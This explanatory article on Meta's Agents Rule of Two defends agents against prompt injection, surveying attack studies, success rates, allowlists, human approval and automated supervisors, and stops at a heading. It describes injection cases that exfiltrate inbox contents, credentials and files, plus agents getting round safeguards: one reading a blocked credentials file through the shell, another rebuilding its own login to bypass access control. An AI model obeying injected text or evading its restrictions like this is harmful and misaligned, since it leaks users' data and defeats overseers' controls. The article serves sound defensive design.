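# Meta's Agents Rule of Two: a design rule for securing AI agents against prompt injection

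## What the rule says and why Meta proposed it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as email, a web browser or a command shell. The model chooses each step based on the text in its context window, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material that the model will read, and the model follows that text as though the user had written it. Meta published the Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025 to limit the harm such an attack can do. This design rule restricts which abilities a developer may combine in one agent.

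Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) introduces the problem with a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, which summarises unread mail from any sender, searches the rest of the inbox for context, and sends replies on the user's behalf. An attacker sends the user a spam email that instructs Email-Bot to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. When Email-Bot processes the spam, the instruction enters its context window. If the model obeys, it reads the inbox and calls its tool for sending new mail, even if the user asked only for a summary. The same weakness would let the attacker send phishing messages to the user's friends. It is also easy to exploit at scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 notes of a similar attack that one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, compromises every agent that summarises it.

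In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traces the weakness to what makes language models useful, their ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language. A model receives everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those on a stranger's web page. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs commands hidden in what should have been plain data. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into producing something its maker doesn't want it to produce. He warns that developers who confuse the two often dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for someone else rather than a problem of their own.

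### The text of the rule

Meta's rule applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Until then, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a production database. A session is one continuous run of the agent on one context window, and a new session starts with a fresh one. The boundary between sessions matters because injected text can steer the model only while that text is in the context window.

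Some tasks need all three properties in a single session. Meta says an agent doing such a task should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation". Email-Bot as first described has all three properties, so its developer must either supervise it or remove one by blocking mail from strangers, cutting off access to private data, or restricting whom it can write to.

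The rule classifies an agent by what it can do, so an assistant with a tool for sending mail has [C] even if it has never sent any. A reviewer can therefore classify an agent from its tools, permissions and data sources without predicting how the model will behave. Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of risks "deterministically", which is best read as meaning that the reduction comes from limits that ordinary software enforces, whatever the model has read. Meta aims the rule only at the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection. It leaves out lesser ones, such as misinformation in the agent's answer, and hazards that need no attacker, such as the agent's own mistakes.

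### Two older rules behind it

Meta credits two sources for the rule. One is the lethal trifecta, which Willison described in June 2025 as the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that an agent with all three gives an attacker an easy way to steal the data. One of his examples is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models. That server alone could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also access private code repositories and open pull requests that exposed their contents.

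The trifecta describes only data theft. Suppose a customer-service agent reads messages from strangers and can close accounts. An injected message might make it close a thousand accounts without any private data leaving the company. Meta kept the untrusted content part of Willison's trifecta almost unchanged as [A] and widened the other two. Private data became "sensitive systems or private data", and external communication became the ability to "change state or communicate externally". Under Meta's rule, the customer-service agent has all three properties. Willison (2025) welcomed the change in *New prompt injection papers* because the trifecta had left out risks he considers even nastier than theft.

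The name comes from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds the Chrome browser. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, programmers should pick no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. The project adopted the rule in 2019. In August 2025, some weeks before Meta's post, Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, noted that it resembled his trifecta.

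Chromium considers an input untrustworthy if it comes from an untrustworthy source or has a format that is hard to parse, as nearly all formats are. An unsafe language, such as C or C++, lacks protection against memory corruption, the kind of bug that lets a malformed image overwrite parts of a running program. High privilege is relative, but it includes any process that can do whatever the logged-in person can do. A bug in code that combines all three usually rates as high or critical in severity, so Chrome's security team generally refuses new code of this kind. A programmer can satisfy the team by rewriting the code in a safe language, moving it into a sandbox (an isolated process with few privileges), or verifying cryptographically that the input comes from a trustworthy source. Some older Chromium code still breaks the rule.

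For agents, the natural counterpart of the unsafe language is the model itself, because a crafted sentence can take over an agent much as a crafted image can take over a program written in C++. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* make much the same assumption about models inside the browser. They class models with other memory-unsafe code because of the languages programmers implement them in. They also warn more broadly that developers must assume that an attacker who can control any input to a model controls all of its output.

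But an agent always contains a model, so this element is always present. Browser engineers face a similar situation. *What Your Browser Can Teach You…* (2024), a set of LeadDev talk slides, notes that the browser's code is in C++, which makes the unsafe language "a given", and concludes that untrustworthy inputs and high privilege must stay apart. A strict copy of Chromium's rule would therefore forbid an agent that reads untrusted text from having any significant privilege.

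Meta's version is more permissive. None of its three properties represents the model. It splits privilege into what the agent can reach [B] and what it can do [C], and lets an agent that reads untrusted text keep either one.

There is a reasonable case for the division, because a hijacked agent still has to act through its tools, and software outside the model can withhold one tool while leaving another in place. By contrast, an attacker who takes over a browser process through memory corruption immediately gains everything that process can do. Stealing the contents of an inbox takes an agent two steps, reading the mail and sending it out. Meta therefore describes the attack as a chain from [A] through [B] to [C], which a developer can break at any link. This reasoning is strongest for theft. For harm that takes a single step, such as deleting files, the rule's protection depends largely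 on how broadly the developer interprets "sensitive systems". An agent that browses the open web and can delete files complies only if those files aren't counted as sensitive.

Chromium's programmers can often avoid their trade-off by switching to a memory-safe language such as Rust. The equivalent for agents would be a model that reliably detected and refused prompt injection. Such a model would make Meta's rule unnecessary, but Meta says nobody has one yet.

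### Why Meta does not rely on catching the attack

Developers can try to stop an injection from working, by training the model to ignore it or by filtering it out, or they can limit what a hijacked agent is able to do. Meta's rule limits the agent, because Meta considers prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a similar reason for its own designs. Its *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from its "blast radius", the damage it could do. Training and filters affect only what a model tends to do, but no injected instruction can send out a password that never enters the sandbox.

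Willison objects to vendors advertising filters that catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. An attacker whose first wording fails can try another.

Three weeks before Meta's post, a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which examined 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. Developers usually test such defences on a fixed list of known attacks, or with generic automated attacks that use little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries a text, observes how the defended system responds, and uses the result to write a better one. They automated this loop in three ways. The first used gradients, which show how a change to the input would shift the model's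 output. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and the third ran an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the mutations. They also ran an online competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and, as Willison reported, $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences rely on prompting. One marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks got past them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained specifically to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. The human attackers defeated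 every defence. On a subset of cases that allowed a direct comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

Meta recommends its own classifier, Prompt Guard, as a complement to the rule, but the search attack got past it more than 90% of the time. Two other detectors did no better, and PIGuard, the most resistant, still let through 71%. The search could see each detector's confidence score, which helped it, but the successful texts suggest that this wasn't the only reason the detectors failed. One text, written against another company's detector, posed as an office policy note requiring staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain temporary file. Little in it looks malicious out of context, and a filter strict enough to stop it would also stop a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still see a limited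 use for detectors against unsophisticated attacks. That fits the supporting role Meta gives Prompt Guard, but it would be a poor basis for letting an agent have all three properties unsupervised.

These experiments assumed an attacker with ample computing power and tested whether a defence could fail, not how often agents fail in ordinary use.

### How far newer models have changed the picture

Models have become much harder to hijack since then. Around the time of Meta's post, a single strong attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and the rate rose to 63% with 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By May 2026, Anthropic had reported rates for Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% with one attempt and 5 to 6% with 100 adaptive attempts, also on a Gray Swan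 benchmark.

Even a 0.1% success rate is a risk, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, that chance is 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. The table compares the formula with published results.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | If attempts were independent | Reported |
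|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The reported figures are all lower, most clearly for Opus 4.5. For the other two models, rounding in the one-attempt rate could account for the gap. The likely reason is that weaknesses are concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time in one scenario out of 50 and never works in the other 49. The average success rate is 0.1%, but even 1,000 attempts per scenario would break only that one scenario, or 2% of the total. Anthropic saw this kind of clustering in one of its tests of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, where five of 2,800 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

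Other dependencies favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, and a text that works once may work on every copy of the same agent. The formula therefore explains roughly why small rates add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular deployment.

The one-attempt rate also depends on the attacker, as Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, show. On a fixed Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks, the success rate was 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% after 15. For the best model from another developer, it was 9.2% after 15. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker for coding agents and trained it on the same 40 scenarios used to test it. This attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before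 the model acts on them reduced the rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

Anthropic describes this test as highly permissive, which is fair, since the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and had practised on the same cases. In the run without probes, every successful attack came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that receives some requests from Anthropic's safety classifiers. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This only partly reassures someone deploying the product, because the older model is part of it.

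Results for browser agents are more encouraging. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios within Anthropic's own software. Fable 5.1, with its strongest safeguards on, also withstood every attack in 110 browser scenarios. But those attacks came from earlier testing against an older model, so the result is weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts to the new one. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026.

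Meta never specified how reliable detection and refusal would have to be before the rule no longer applied. A developer whose agent only browses, inside a well-defended product, could argue that they are nearly reliable enough. That argument is hard to make for a coding agent when a determined attacker can still break 36 of 40 scenarios with the probes running.

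## Applying the rule: classify the agent, then remove one property

Meta illustrates its rule with examples and doesn't set out a method, but the text of the rule implies five steps:

1. List every data source the agent can read and every tool it can call.
2. Mark each one [A], [B] or [C], using more than one label where needed.
3. Check whether a single session can reach all three properties.
4. If it can, choose which property to remove or restrict.
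5. Enforce that choice in software outside the model.

### Listing and marking

A list of permissions isn't enough to classify an agent, because it doesn't show whether the agent reads text written by strangers. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), which examines how add-ons for agents form dangerous combinations, looks for only two parts of Willison's trifecta in an agent's capabilities. It treats the third, exposure to untrusted content, as the way an attack arrives. Permission to read support tickets looks the same whether employees or the public write them, so the developer has to find out who can write to each source. Vetting the tool isn't enough either. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks and then loads a README file containing an injection.

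Tools often need to be split into separate permissions before they can be marked. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, defines 15 permissions for office agents and separates reading from writing wherever the security implications differ. Reading a company's chat channels is [B], and also [A] if outsiders can post there, while posting to them is [C]. The marks also go out of date. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector, and advises companies to review such changes before agents can use them.

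For Meta's Email-Bot, the marks look like this:

| Part of Email-Bot | Marks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New mail from any sender | [A] and [B] | Anyone can write to it, and much of it is private |
| Search of the existing inbox | [A] and [B] | It holds private correspondence alongside old mail from strangers |
| Tool for sending mail | [C] | It communicates externally |
| Display of the summary | [C], if it loads remote images | Loading an image sends a request to the server that hosts it |

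The inbox counts as both [A] and [B]. Keeping the bot away from unread mail would not remove [A], because a search can still return last month's spam.

Meta's example leaves out the display, which is easy to overlook. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI, in which a request to summarise recent mail leaked the contents of dozens of other messages. The data could leak because the assistant's display was able to load images from an approved Google domain.

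### Enforcing the choice outside the model

If a developer writes "never email strangers" into Email-Bot's instructions, an injection could override that line. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that "there is no backstop" when a restriction depends on the agent's own compliance.

The software that enforces a restriction also has to block every other way of getting the same result. By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its model from opening certain files, including one that held credentials. In a demonstration that Willison described in November 2025, the model couldn't open that file with its file-reading tools, so it used the command shell to read it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends controls in the operating system because an application can inspect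 a command before it runs but can't monitor what the resulting program does.

Software can choose which property to remove as well as enforce the removal. Noyan proposes a fixed filter that checks an agent's permissions before issuing them. If the permissions would let the agent read a company database and also send external email or make web requests, the filter drops the external permission. It does this even if the agent reads only trusted text, so it is stricter than Meta's rule, but the developer doesn't have to judge whose text to trust. Noyan has released a dataset for evaluating the design but leaves the evaluation to later work.

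### Three ways to redesign Email-Bot

In Meta's [BC] version, the bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The user loses summaries of all other mail, including messages from new clients or a child's school. The filter must also cover searches of old mail. It fails if a friend forwards a stranger's message or if an attacker takes over the friend's account.

In the [AC] version, the bot has no access to sensitive data or systems, and Meta suggests running it in a test environment. An injection there can make the bot send mail, but the bot has no private data to include. This setup is sensible for developing an email assistant but unsuitable for offering one, since the assistant needs the user's own mail to be useful. The test environment also stops being [AC] if a developer fills it with real messages.

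In the [AB] version, the bot reads everything but can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The user loses automatic replies to new correspondents. For most people this is the best of the three versions, because removing either [A] or [B] cuts the bot off from much of the inbox. Willison also thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove.

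A message to a trusted recipient can still leak data. In May 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain remote images, so opening one could send data to an attacker. Developers who restrict recipients should therefore also restrict what messages can contain.

### A travel assistant that cannot communicate freely [AB]

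Meta's travel assistant searches the web for information about destinations and uses the customer's private details to make bookings. To restrict [C], Meta requires a person to confirm every action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit, and lets the assistant open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones it wrote itself.

The restriction on addresses is necessary because reading a page also sends data to the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain private data, which the receiving site can log. The request may happen in the background, such as when a program previews a link, so the user may never notice.

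OpenAI compares the exact address with an index built by a web crawler that has no access to users' conversations. An address the crawler has already found in public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets. For any other address, the agent must try a different site or the user sees a warning. According to OpenAI, a list of reputable sites isn't enough because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere.

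An agent can leak data even if it is banned from composing web addresses. Claude's tool for fetching web pages accepted addresses from the user, from search results, and from links in pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul used the links in fetched pages to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Claude's choice of links revealed the information, so a check that considered each address separately could have missed the leak. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

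The same problem arises with destinations that a developer has deliberately allowed. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, could send traffic only to domains on an allowlist. The list included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to run. Outside researchers showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter let the files through because the destination was approved.

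Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it permits everything a visitor can do on that domain. Anthropic's fix allows only requests that carry the session's own credentials. Approved domains can also change hands. In September 2025, Willison noted that Salesforce's agent product still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Security researchers were able to register the domain and receive customer data there.

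These restrictions make the assistant less useful. Many travel sites put the dates and destination into the address of a search page, so an assistant that can't compose addresses can't run that search. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that strict allowlists conflict directly with agents that need to browse or do research, and that each new integration adds maintenance.

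ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode shows how much functionality a commercial product may have to give up. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing is limited to cached pages so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, the setting also disables deep research, agent mode and file downloads. An injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still distort the answer, and some risk of data theft remains, for example through connected apps that stay enabled.

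### A web research assistant without private data [AC]

Meta's research assistant fills in forms, sends requests to any address and reads the responses, so Meta restricts [B]. The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins or other session data. The assistant has little access to private information beyond the user's first prompt, and it tells the user how their data might be shared. As a result, it can't use anything that requires the user's login, such as a journal subscription, or draw on the user's own files.

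The first prompt is an obvious weak point. A user who asks for specialists in a particular illness near their home has already disclosed a medical fact and a rough location. Injected instructions on a web page can't reach the user's medical records, but they could make the assistant pass on what the prompt contains.

Blocking all such disclosure would make the research impossible, since a search engine has to receive the query. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the company's compromise for searches and page visits in ChatGPT's deep research tool. Software tries to detect when the agent would send a third party something it learned in the conversation, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. In effect, this partially restricts [C] for an agent that already lacks most of [B].

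The sandbox can also acquire [B] over time. NVIDIA warns that long-running sandboxes accumulate cached credentials and material from earlier projects, and recommends either using temporary sandboxes or rebuilding long-running ones on a schedule. Without these measures, an agent correctly classified as [AC] at launch may later have all three properties.

### An internal coding agent that reads only trusted text [BC]

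The agent in Meta's third example writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure. It can change some production systems, and its developers want as few human interruptions as possible, so [A] is the property left to restrict. Meta filters every data source by "author-lineage", the record of who wrote each item, before anything enters the context window. People can review blocked items and release any that the filter blocked by mistake.

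GitHub has built a filter of this kind for agents on its platform. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter ranks each issue, comment and code change by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. At the "approved" setting, the agent sees contributions from the project's owners, members and collaborators. A gateway removes a stranger's comment before it reaches the model, but a maintainer can release it by adding a label.

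The agent cannot read outside bug reports until someone has checked them, and under Meta's rule it would also lose access to the open web. For agents that sort incoming reports, GitHub suggests a lower setting that lets in content from regular outside contributors. An agent with that setting has [A] again, at least in part, so its developer needs to reconsider [B] and [C].

The main weakness is that these records identify who posted a text, but someone else may have written it. A trusted colleague can forward a stranger's message or copy it into a ticket. GitHub counts everything in a private repository as approved, so a customer complaint that an employee pastes there would pass the filter. Software can also forward a stranger's text automatically. In August 2025, Willison described an attack in which a company's systems turned an email to its support desk into an internal ticket, and a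 coding agent that read the ticket could be made to send out a secret from the developer's code. GitHub also acknowledges that its filter fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account.

Users can also deliver an attack without knowing it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to run a prepared prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt read like routine task instructions but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Filtering input by author would not have helped, because the prompt came from the authorised user. Anthropic concluded that the only dependable defence was to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach and block the outgoing connection. A [BC] agent therefore benefits from limits on [B] and [C] even though the rule doesn't require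 them.

If the agent needs some information from strangers, a second agent can read their text for it. *L3M* (2026) describes this arrangement for an agent that sorts public bug reports. An ordinary program gives each report to a fresh model that has no network access and none of the project's files. The model judges whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. The program accepts only one of three fixed words as the answer, and the sorting agent receives only that word.

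A choice among three answers carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more. An attacker can still make the answer wrong but can't pass a sentence of instructions through it. The protection disappears if the sorting agent also opens the report. It weakens if the reader is allowed to reply in free text, since the reply could contain an injection. Anthropic warns against treating a subordinate agent's output as more trustworthy than the material it read.

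### Changing configuration within a session

Meta also allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session. Its example agent starts in [AC], with internet access, and makes "a one-way switch" to [B] by disabling communication when it accesses internal systems.

Suppose a company wants an agent to look up a newly published software flaw and then check whether its own systems use the affected library, a task that Noyan also discusses. With Meta's switch, the session would run as follows:

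| Step | What happens | What the context window contains | Can the agent send data or change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads public reports about the flaw | Public text, possibly with an injection | Yes |
| 2 | Software outside the model turns off communication and write access | The same | No |
| 3 | The agent searches internal systems for the library | The possible injection and private data | No |
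| 4 | The agent reports its findings to the user | The same | No |
| 5 | The session ends | Nothing | Only in a new session |

Meta mentions only communication at the second step. But [C] includes changing state, so the agent's access to internal systems must also be read-only. Otherwise, an injection from the first step could make the agent alter or delete records in the third step.

The switch has to be permanent because the injected text stays in the context window. If communication came back on after the third step, that text could make the agent send out everything it had just read, including a list of the company's unpatched systems. The model must have no part in deciding whether to restore communication, because an attacker could give it a convincing reason to do so. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a similar rule. After an agent reads untrusted content, it may continue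 with low-risk work such as summarising, but it regains its other abilities only after a context reset or a clearance procedure outside the model.

A new session restores communication safely only if it starts without content from the old one. A copied summary or stored memory could bring over both the private data and the injection. Turning off Lockdown Mode for a single chat carries a similar risk if that chat already contains both private material and text from a stranger, so it is safer to start a new chat.

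Private data can leak even if the agent reads it before any untrusted text, though Meta's chain runs from [A] to [B] to [C]. Suppose an agent reads a confidential contract, loses access to the company's files, and then opens a web page containing an injection. The contract is still in the context window, and the injection can make the agent send it out. A leak becomes possible once private data and untrusted text have both entered the session, in either order, so communication must be off from then on.

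The formal model behind GitHub's filter handles this by giving data separate labels for secrecy and trustworthiness. An agent cleared to read a private repository may write only to places with an equal or higher secrecy label, regardless of what it reads first. GitHub tracks these secrecy labels but doesn't yet use them to block leaks.

Removing access early works if the private data never reaches the model. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases in the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex. The setup phase can use the network and any secrets needed to install software. The system removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. Removing access early also protects systems from damage, because an injection can't delete records in a database that the agent can no longer reach.

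## When an agent needs all three properties

Some useful agents need all three properties. An assistant that answers a stranger's email by checking the user's calendar and booking a meeting has all of them in one session. For an agent like this, Meta's rule requires supervision through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". Meta doesn't define "reliable", so the developer has to decide what qualifies.

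Some designs that count as having only two properties, such as Meta's [AB] travel assistant, also use human approval. The same approval step could satisfy the supervision clause for an agent with all three. Whether an agent is classified as having two properties or three therefore matters less than the quality of the approval. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning.

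### What a sound approval step needs

Human approval protects a user only if software outside the agent enforces it, the person approving sees the actual action, and requests are rare enough for that person to read them.

To enforce approval, the program that carries out an action should wait for the person to answer directly, through a channel the agent can't write to. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved control of its Azure SRE Agent out of the model and into the surrounding software. In an early test, the agent's temporary GitHub credential expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for reuse. A person had agreed to the login, but the agent had bypassed the software meant to decide what it could access. Microsoft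 notes that this was ordinary agent behaviour and involved no attacker.

The agent also has to ask for approval before anything runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, a downloaded project included a settings file containing a command. Claude Code ran the command at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

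The approval screen should display the exact tool call that is waiting to run. If Email-Bot writes its own description, an injection can make it describe a message addressed to an attacker as a routine reply. The screen should therefore show the full address, the text and any attachments, and a later change to any of them should trigger a new approval request.

The person must also be able to understand what the screen shows. Anthropic expects most Claude Code users to be able to read a shell command, but it doesn't expect this of the office workers who use Claude Cowork. It therefore gave Cowork a fixed boundary, a virtual machine, instead of relying on users' judgement.

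Even an expert can approve an accurate request and misjudge its effect. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell a coding agent to fetch model files before running the tests. The command looks ordinary, but the program it downloads could send out all the data it can access, so the agent needs a sandbox even when a person approves its commands.

### How well people review requests

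Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one the more they saw.

The approval rate alone doesn't show that people were careless. If 93 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%. A reviewer who refused 7% at random without reading any requests would have the same rate. To tell these reviewers apart, a developer needs to know how often people approve requests they should refuse.

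Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

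These are poor results for a safeguard that is supposed to stop a hijacked agent, even allowing for the study's limitations. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study while promoting a replacement for the prompts. And people may well look harder at an unexpected payment than at another line of code.

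The most direct remedy is to ask the user for permission less often. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent read files and write within its workspace but blocks network access by default. This reduced permission prompts by 84%, so a session with 60 prompts would have about ten. The experiment suggests that fewer prompts would help but wouldn't be enough, since even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands.

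The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as its frequency. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The higher figure suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't prove that they are better at spotting danger in them, because they may reject a plan simply because they dislike the approach. A developer could therefore ask the user to approve a whole task, such as sending four invoices to four named clients, instead of a dozen separate steps. Software would then have to restrict the agent to those clients and invoices, because an injection may arrive after the user has approved the plan.

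Users who tire of permission prompts find ways to stop them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a standing rule allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program, so they amounted to approving everything in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

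Experienced users also approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they interrupt the agent more. Interrupting can work when an agent gradually drifts off its task, but it offers little protection against data theft, because a single request can send the data out before anyone reacts.

### Automated supervisors

In its 2025 post, Meta anticipates agents that work in the background, where asking a person for approval would be "disruptive or ineffective". It hopes to develop automated supervision for these agents, using oversight agents and LlamaFirewall, its open-source platform for coordinating an agent's protections. Meta describes this as research and, for now, prefers ordinary software restrictions and human approval.

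Anthropic has gone further with Claude Code's auto mode, which it made the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. A language model classifier checks the agent's tool calls and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

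According to Samsen Knowledge, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning. Like showing a person the real action, this prevents a hijacked agent from using its reasoning to persuade its supervisor to approve the action.

Auto mode's miss rate depends on what it has to catch:

| Test | What auto mode had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
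| Anthropic's figure from May 2026 | Overeager actions, which exceed what the user asked for | About 17% |
| Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks on coding sessions | Synthetic attacks, including data theft | 12% at first, 7% after improvements |

Anthropic's claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager behaviour comes from the first row. That row covers an agent going too far on its own initiative, so it doesn't measure protection against prompt injection. The attacks in the last row are closer to what Meta's rule addresses. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed them to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't an estimate for real traffic. Anthropic had also seen some of these attacks while improving the classifier.

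Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested prompt injection directly. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% with no additional safeguards, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than their supervisor's effectiveness. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model. If the scenarios are treated as a random sample, zero successes in 72 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 4% of similar scenarios being vulnerable.

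Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists injection.

Whether such a supervisor counts as "reliable" depends on the standard. Meta's wording treats human approval as reliable, and auto mode did far better than the people in Anthropic's experiment. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so differences between users or their tasks could explain part of that gap.

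If a supervisor misses 7% of harmful actions, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 52% chance of getting at least one through. Repeated blocks may alert the user, but supervision still provides much weaker assurance than removing one of the three properties.

Adding a tired human reviewer may provide little extra protection. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. A second layer helps much more when it catches what the first one misses, as a sandbox can.

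A supervisor that can err is therefore reasonable for actions that are easy to undo, but it shouldn't be the only barrier to irreversible ones. Anthropic similarly describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Those reviews are more likely to work if they are rare.

Ordinary software is often the best choice for what Meta calls "another reliable means of validation". A payment program can check that the recipient is on the user's list and that the amount is below a limit, and the result doesn't depend on what the model has read. Such a check works only when the developer can define acceptable actions in advance.

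Language models can help write those checks. An article for the engineering conference @Scale (2026) describes classifiers that Meta uses to score the risk of its internal tools, for example by separating operations that only read data from those that delete it. If a developer locks these scores before an agent starts, text that the agent reads later can't change them. Ordinary software can then require approval for every high-risk operation.

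### Muse, Meta's own agent with all three properties

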